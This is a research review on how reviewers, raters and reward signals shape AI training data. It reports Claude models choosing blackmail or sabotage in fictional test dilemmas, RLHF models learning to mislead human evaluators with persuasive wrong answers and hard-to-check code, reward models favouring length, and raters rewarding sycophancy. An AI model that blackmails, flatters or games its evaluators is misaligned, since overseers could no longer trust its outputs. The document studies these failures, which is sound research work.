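Someone reviewing an assistant's behaviour can make a similar mistake by checking what the assistant did and ignoring how it explained the choice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

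The researchers first generated similar dilemmas, had a language model review the responses, and kept only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 accepted transcripts lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

Next the researchers added an instruction when the model wrote the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted it before training. The language model again kept only transcripts with good behaviour. The responses now discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Both sets of transcripts had passed the same test of behaviour, so the test failed to measure most of what made a transcript useful. The researchers credit the ethical reasoning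 in the responses, but the deleted instructions may also have changed them in other ways, such as making them more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Training on close copies of the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem solved. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

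Other material generalised better. In one dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well on the test as about 85 million tokens of the close copies, which had lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an audit. Texts that weren't demonstrations helped too. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

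Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the last step in producing it, in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. Label Studio's option to fix an item before accepting it may therefore matter more than it seems to, because a reviewer who can only accept or reject items can't add a good explanation if no contributor wrote one. However, the reviewer was a language model, and Kutasov and colleagues did not compare it with human reviewers.

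### How reviewers keep or discard robot recordings

A robot demonstration is usually a recording of a person steering the robot through a task. Developers train a policy, a model that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, to imitate these recordings. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 310,000 recordings totalling more than 1,000 hours, so one person would need about half a year of full-time work to watch them all once at normal speed.

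Projects set different standards. For *IMBench* (2026), a set of robot tests, an annotator rates each recording from 1 to 5 and discards anything below 4. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a frame-by-frame check against fixed rules. Reviewers reject a recording if the robot responds 300 milliseconds or more after the operator's command, the gripper opens and closes rapidly for no reason, or a person blocks much of the camera's view. These rules mostly catch technical faults, while a 1-to-5 rating lets annotators apply their own idea of a good performance.

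*Visible Touch* (2026), a project on robots that sense contact, reports that reviewing recordings afterwards "biased the dataset toward shorter, less recoverable trajectories". The project therefore left success out of its acceptance rule and discarded only the three of 400 recordings in which the robot never started the task. This is the most direct report among these projects of reviewers skewing robot data, although it gives no figures for the bias or its effect on a policy.

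This bias could do harm. A recording in which the operator drops a cup and picks it up again is long and looks clumsy, but it shows the robot what to do after dropping a cup. If a robot trained on clean recordings slipped in 20 per cent of attempts and never recovered, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. A robot trained on messier recordings might slip in 30 per cent of attempts, but if it recovered from two thirds of those slips, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Reward models for robots may have a similar weakness. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) cites work in which several of them gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour and shortcuts because their training data consisted almost entirely of successes.

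Operators can also learn a reviewer's standard. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes software that gives operators feedback after each recording on things like smoothness, stalls and progress. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received immediate feedback improved faster than the other two. One person is very little evidence, and better-looking recordings are useful only if robots trained on them perform better.

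### Quality labels and trained robots

Several groups have tested whether they do. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each recording by how much it contributes to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

the mutual information between the robot's situation S and its action A. H(A) is large when the dataset contains many different actions, and H(A | S) is small when the situation makes the action predictable. A high score therefore means varied movements that a policy can learn to predict. The scores generally agreed well with experts' quality labels, and in one simulated task, filtering by score raised the policy's success rate by more than 10 points.

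In one experiment, a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, and half of the 60 recordings contained deliberate mistakes. A policy trained on the half with the highest quality scores did much better than one trained on a random half, but training on all 60 worked slightly better still. That small difference may be chance, since each policy had only 15 trials. If it isn't, the policy probably needed more data, even bad data, because the task was hard.

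Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate a recording's effect on the policy directly, with a technique called influence functions. If J is the policy's average result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1, and ε is a small extra weight on one recording during training, the recording's influence is

dJ/dε.

Retraining the policy for every recording to compute this would be far too slow, so the researchers train it once and run it 25 to 100 times. For each action in a run, they estimate how much each recording made that action more likely. They add these estimates to the recording's total if the run succeeded and subtract them if it failed, then remove the recordings with the lowest totals.

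On RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks, the mutual-information method kept recordings with better human labels, but policies trained on the influence method's choices did as well or better. Agia and colleagues conclude that what people see as quality isn't necessarily what makes a policy succeed. RoboMimic's labels weaken this evidence because they grade each operator, not each recording, and someone who watched every recording might have chosen better.

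Their experiments on a real robot show more clearly what a reviewer could miss. In one, the robot had to move a box under a shelf. The operator slid the box in 80 recordings and picked it up and put it down first in 40. Sliding looks smoother and takes a single step. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy trained on all the recordings failed every time. With recordings curated by influence, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. The mutual-information method had scored the lifting recordings lower because they varied more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a reviewer, though, since the influence method used runs with the altered box and a reviewer would have seen only the original recordings.

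In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out sideways if it stood alone and upward if another book lay on top. All 120 recordings were successful. But 60 of the 80 with a white background showed the sideways pull, so the policy often pulled sideways when the background was white, even if there was a book on top, which then fell. The policy succeeded 44 per cent of the time before curation and 84 per cent after. A reviewer who judges recordings one at a time can't see this problem, just as nobody could find SNLI's clues by reading one hypothesis.

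Influence methods still rely partly on human judgement. The version in *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures how much each recording helps a policy reproduce a small set of exemplary demonstrations, which someone has to choose. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) argues that human definitions of quality don't always suit a robot's abilities, and uses the policy's successes and failures instead. This method couldn't be applied to the box task because the policy never succeeded.

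Automatic scores can also reward the wrong thing. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), Bedi added defects to 40 per cent of the recordings of a simulated task and trained every policy on exactly 150 recordings. In one version, the gripper released the object too early in the defective recordings. A score for smooth movement ranked a random good recording above a random defective one only 24 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be chance. Policies trained on recordings selected with this score succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 36 per cent without filtering and 63 per cent with perfect filtering. The gap between 27 and 36 per cent is within the noise of three training runs, and Bedi chose the defect partly because scores of this kind would miss it.

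In a follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), a policy trained on recordings selected with the best defect-detecting score succeeded only 13 per cent of the time, while one trained using a weaker detector succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The result is hard to interpret because only 16 of the 80 recordings were good and 60 were selected with each score, so even a perfect detector would have left at least 44 defective recordings in the training data. The outcome must have depended heavily on which defective recordings remained.

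### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of a human reviewer. To do so, researchers would have several reviewers judge the same submissions, collected from contributors who didn't know the reviewers' standards. They would train a separate copy of one base model on the items each reviewer accepted, using the same number of items for each prompt, and train another copy on a random selection. Every reviewer would then judge answers from every model without knowing which model wrote them, and independent experts would score the answers against the intended goal.

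If reviewers' criteria become the training objective, each model should be rated highest by the reviewer who selected its training data. The covariance formula for selection also predicts how much two models should differ in a trait such as polish. A second round, in which contributors saw one reviewer's decisions before writing more examples, would separately measure how contributors adapt.

The effect could be hard to detect. Suppose two reviewers each accept 60 per cent of the submissions and agree on 80 per cent of their decisions. Half of the pool is then accepted by both, and these shared items make up five sixths of each accepted set. If 90 per cent of the remaining items are polished in one set and 30 per cent in the other, the overall share of polished items differs by only 10 percentage points. About 400 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect a difference of that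 size, but the researchers would also need several training runs per reviewer to rule out chance variation between runs.

Testing whether low-ranked examples are as useful as high-ranked ones also requires equal amounts of each. For *AgentBrew* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 rank recordings of AI agents at work and trained a model on increasing shares of them. Accuracy rose from 10.7 per cent with the top 15 per cent of recordings to 14.2 per cent with all of them. This shows that adding the low-ranked recordings helped, but not that they were as useful as the others.

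As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full experiment with human reviewers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) ran a partly similar experiment on web text for the first stage of training, comparing automatic filters that each kept about 15 per cent of the same collection. The filter that best matched human annotators ranked a document they liked above one they didn't about 82 per cent of the time, and the model trained on its selection scored 28.5 per cent on a set of tests. Several simpler filters managed only about 73 per cent on the same ranking measure, but their models scored above 31 per cent on the tests. The annotators' taste seems to have been a poor guide to useful training text, although the filter that best matched it may also have differed from the others in unrelated ways.

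| Study | How the researchers filtered the data | Same pool | Equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | A language model's verdict, or a reward model's score | Probably | In some comparisons |
| Agia and colleagues | Influence, automatic quality scores, or one set of human labels | Yes | Yes |
| Bedi | Seven automatic scores | Yes | Yes |
| *DataComp-LM* | Automatic filters that matched people to different degrees | Yes | Roughly |

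Data companies could run a smaller version from their own records. If two reviewers have independently judged the same submissions, the company already has two filtered datasets and would only have to train a model on each.

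## What preference datasets show about raters' criteria

A preference dataset records both the answer raters chose and the one they rejected, so researchers can infer raters' criteria even if nobody asked for their reasons. For example, they can take the pairs where only one answer has a numbered list and count how often raters chose that answer. If they chose it much more than half the time, they may favour lists.

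Raters may also favour a feature that often accompanies lists, such as length. Suppose they care only about length and pick the longer answer 65 per cent of the time. If the answer with the list is longer in 80 per cent of pairs, it will win 59 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35), even though no rater cares about lists. The usual remedy is a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant, but it can only account for features that someone has measured.

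### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a regression to find out whether raters reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project in which crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" for themselves. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. For feature i, the score φ_i was +1 or −1 if one of the answers had more of it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then fitted

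P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁φ₁ + … + w₂₃φ₂₃).

In a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the weights estimate the raters' criterion. One such model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

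Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. For this reason, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade both how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where users compare answers from two models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

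Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter, because the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Their LMArena figures fit this argument poorly, since the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, however, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The gaps are also raw differences that don't control for length or quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if raters reward agreement only with valid claims, a reward model may learn from them that agreement is good in general.

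### Finding features without a list

Sharma and colleagues could find only preferences that they had thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that extracts the features from the data. They first convert the two answers in each comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. The result represents how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it.

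They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and only about four are active for a typical pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable kind of difference.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a second language model uses it to judge which answer has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if these judgements don't correlate with its actual values. For each remaining feature, they fit

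P(A preferred to B) = σ(c + bz + dℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and c, b and d are numbers that the regression estimates. If b is positive, answers with more of the feature tend to beat equally long answers with less of it. Each regression controls for length but not for the other features, so one feature can still get the credit for another that usually accompanies it.

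Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. The change is answer A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, a 20-point effect means the answer with more of the feature wins 60 per cent of the time. On this scale, the six-point effect that Sharma and colleagues found would be about 12 points.

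The researchers tested how much the features explain by calculating how often a predictor gives a higher score to a pair in which response A won than to one in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766, and on average the features recovered 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance. Some Community Alignment annotators had written reasons for their choices. These matched at least one of a pair's active features 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for inactive features. The features therefore seem to reflect much of the criterion, though probably not the part that concerns accuracy. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

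The steps before the regression identify the ways in which the paired answers differ, without using the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer raters choose. If both answers to every party prompt contained five ideas, no one could tell from the raters' choices whether they wanted five, however strongly they felt.

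PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the answers they collected vary in different ways. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers come from one model that the researchers prompted for "diverse values", and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice. PRISM's ratings can therefore reveal more about raters' views on refusals, while Community Alignment's can reveal more about their views on particular values. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for ratings.

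### Conflicting criteria

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Most of the preferences they found were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
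| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

HH-RLHF raters preferred models to refuse unethical requests, while LMArena users voted heavily against refusals. LMArena users may vote this way because people who visit a site to try out models want their requests fulfilled. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both would receive contradictory signals about refusal.

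In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. Its overall performance didn't suffer.

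This experiment is stronger evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. It shows that a fairly small set of choices had made the reward model much less safe, though a score of 46.2 per cent is still poor and the researchers didn't train a chatbot. The relabelling corrects an error if the raters were meant to apply the developer's criteria, but if they were meant to report what users like, it replaces their judgement with the developer's.

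The sustainability result shows how misleading a correlation can be. Answers that emphasised sustainability did very badly in Community Alignment, yet 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The raters were probably, and sensibly, marking down answers that strayed off topic. But a reward model could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it, because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that didn't influence the raters.

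### Turning choices into written principles

In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a list of written principles and have it judge answers by them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues reverse the process and look for the short list of principles that best reproduces choices people have already made. A language model reads each pair of answers along with the rater's choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers keep those whose results match the raters' choices much more often than they contradict them.

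A language model's default choices often match those of human raters, so it may predict the raters' choices well without any principles. To control for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, and extracted principles from half of the reversed choices. On the other half, GPT-4o matched 61 per cent of the reversed choices with the principles and 34 per cent without them, so the principles contained information about the choices.

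Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. Where the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied, it matched raters' choices 73 per cent of the time in AlpacaEval, 72 per cent in PRISM and 62 per cent on LMArena. Choosing the answer that put neutrality above information matched 58 per cent of choices in PRISM but only 41 per cent on LMArena. These results broadly agree with those of Movva and colleagues, although Findeis and colleagues did not adjust the list figures for length.

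Written principles are easier to use than an autoencoder's output because a developer can edit them and give them to a new rater. But the language model may propose only predictable reasons for people's choices. In their own comparison, Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with the autoencoder as with the principles, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the principles missed. Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that none proves what a rater was thinking.

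### Familiar wording and clear structure

Some preferences are hard to put into words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues write the reward, apart from noise, as

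r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x),

where u is the answer's true usefulness, π_base is the probability that a model gives it before any training on human feedback, and α is the strength of the bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Within each pair, the answers had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

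When many answers are equally useful, as with jokes, this bias can determine which one is preferred, and RLHF can amplify it until the model keeps telling the same joke. Zhang and colleagues see it as a central cause of the loss of variety in trained models. The size of the effect is uncertain because they measured α with the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Training also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output either less or more varied than its target.

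Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A clear, well-organised answer may be more probable than a muddled one, and raters would be right to prefer it. Some of the apparent bias toward typical answers could therefore be a preference for good writing.

In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. This preference may be legitimate, since a list of steps is easier to follow than a dense paragraph. On LMArena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the better models may use more headings but win for other reasons. Averages also hide disagreement among annotators, since Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of those in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs.

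Researchers could test this by showing raters two versions of an answer with the same wording, one with headings and one without, and asking which they prefer. They could then time other readers as they look for a fact in each version. If raters prefer headings and readers find the fact faster with them, the raters' criterion serves its purpose. If raters choose headings even in a condolence letter, a model trained on their choices will probably write condolence letters with headings.

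### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these analyses assume that a choice reflects some criterion. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored four open preference datasets with an independent reward model. The recorded winner got the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's mistakes, and GPT-4 made some of the original choices. But Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices are arbitrary, or that the two answers were nearly identical.

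Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that some ratings aren't preferences. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Converse found that many people, asked the same policy question months apart, answered almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, constructed preferences (formed on the spot and dependent on wording or context) and measurement artifacts (caused by problems such as misreading the task).

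In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They had to infer each cause from the text and the scores, and they classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

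They then turned to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and reported that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11 per cent), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (about 7 per cent). The 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of these two results.

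It is also debatable whether these raters were inconsistent. The researchers compared the variation in a rater's scores within each kind of harm, such as self-harm, to the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. By this measure, a rater who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm counts as consistent, while a more discerning rater who gives 10 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for methods counts as inconsistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

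The PluriHarms paraphrases are better evidence. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample, but a stable view of harm seems unlikely to produce such differences.

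Random answers, such as the ratings of "Hello", probably do little damage because they only shrink the differences in reward. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem. If one wording leads most raters to the same judgement and another leads them to the opposite one, adding raters won't help. The rater who gave the greeting three different scores may also have had reasons, such as better or worse alternatives on the screen, or a standard that had changed between ratings.

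Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Plank (2025) defend disagreement as meaningful in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. That study compared raters with one another, while Ghafouri and colleagues mostly compared raters with themselves. Both findings can be right, since raters may hold firm, conflicting views on politics and no view on a greeting.

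A preference can be real even if someone forms it on the spot, as most people would when comparing two cover letters. The useful test is whether the rater makes the same choice after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a change in the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, which they estimate would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost. They acknowledge that this can't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

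Filtering raters by consistency adds another acceptance criterion. On PluriHarms, it would make the ratings stricter about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

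## Experiments that train models on human approval

Researchers can test directly whether a different way of rating produces a better reward model. They change how people rate, or the reward itself, then train a model and measure the difference.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) changed how annotators reviewed preference pairs. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three similar batches of pairs, with more help each time.

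| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that item | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 |

Under the full rules, annotators had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, but still made the final decision. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first small gain could be chance. The last gain is probably real, and because the annotators and the kind of data stayed the same, the procedure is the most likely cause. Practice may have contributed if the annotators worked through the conditions in this order. The researchers didn't train a chatbot for this comparison, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

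### Confident errors

Raters who don't check the facts may judge an answer by how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions that changed their tone. One told them to be cautious and uncertain, another to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers recorded whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

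| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, although the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious answers. Workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, judging by the pay of 60 pence a pair and median earnings of more than £13 an hour.

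Hosking and colleagues checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction. Their percentages for the assertive and cautious answers correspond to about 14 errors in 57 and 6 in 48, so the higher error rate in the assertive answers may be due to chance. The gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is much too large to be chance, though they acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

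A reward model trained on such judgements would probably favour assertive text, and RLHF would then make assertive text more common, as the covariance theorem predicts. There is little direct evidence that RLHF has this effect. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

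### A reward for length alone

Length is easier to isolate because a formula can measure it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with an ordinary reward model, and then again with the reward

1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target length. The reward is highest when n equals L, and nothing else about the answer affects it. Language models that simulate human raters then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

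| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Win rate with a reward model | Win rate with length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Votes on technical forums | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | A language model | 63% | 64% |

Since 50 per cent means no improvement, length alone reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets.

The simulated raters may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and the one trained with a reward model averaged 230, yet they won almost equally often. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model prevents padding, so the model has to reach the target length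 by being more descriptive. A crude reward can therefore improve answers in ways it doesn't measure. It is troubling that the reward models, trained on thousands of preferences, did hardly any better than the length reward.

Raters only mildly preferred longer answers, which won 55.7 per cent of comparisons in WebGPT. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and 98 per cent of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident mainly on those where length predicted the raters' choice. A weak tendency in the ratings can therefore dominate the reward if it is the easiest pattern to learn.

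Balancing the data by length can help. When the researchers removed pairs from Stack until longer answers had no advantage, the resulting model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the ordinary model 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, however, the reward model still strongly favoured longer answers after balancing, and on WebGPT its accuracy fell almost to chance.

### Approval without accuracy

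In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test whether training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. They distinguish the oracle reward, which measures what the developer really wants, from the training reward, a cheaper proxy for human approval.

The first task was answering questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The oracle reward was 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with two training rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, and the other from a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

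The second task was writing programs. A program earned the oracle reward if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the oracle reward's 0.49.

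The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems without knowing which came from the trained model. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
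|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Answers, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If it didn't change at all, the first two columns of figures show how the extra approval was split between right and wrong outputs, because approving another right output removes one wrong verdict and approving another wrong output adds one. With the general reward, right answers account for (9.4 − 7.4)/2 = 1 point of the gain and wrong answers for the other 8.4. For programs, the whole gain came from wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved fewer right answers than before.

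The time limit matters because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before the model was trained, the freelancers were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would make them wrong 50 per cent of the time. The students were more accurate at first but also got worse. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

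The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. In one example, evaluators easily found the mistake in the original model's clearly organised program, which passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

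Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, and the acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it did when models were trained on human approval. This suggests that the approval reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing stories

Other researchers later reran the reading experiment and found that the training code had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. In their appendix, Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's input as the question, the options, and the model's answer and argument.

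Under these conditions, the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained often can't either, but it can still get more reward by making its arguments sound better. In the rerun, the trained models picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

The critics then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to a model that could read longer texts and had it explain its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy rose during training from about half to 72 per cent. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing story can't be the only reason for the original result.

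Besides restoring the text, the critics instructed the new reward model to decide whether the answer was correct and added a separate check that marked any quotation that wasn't in the story. These changes make it more like the oracle reward than like a hurried rater. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models that used the task-specific reward. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

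The original team replied that many developers shorten inputs because they lack the computing power for long ones. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, while describing the work as a "model organism", a simplified case for studying a problem.

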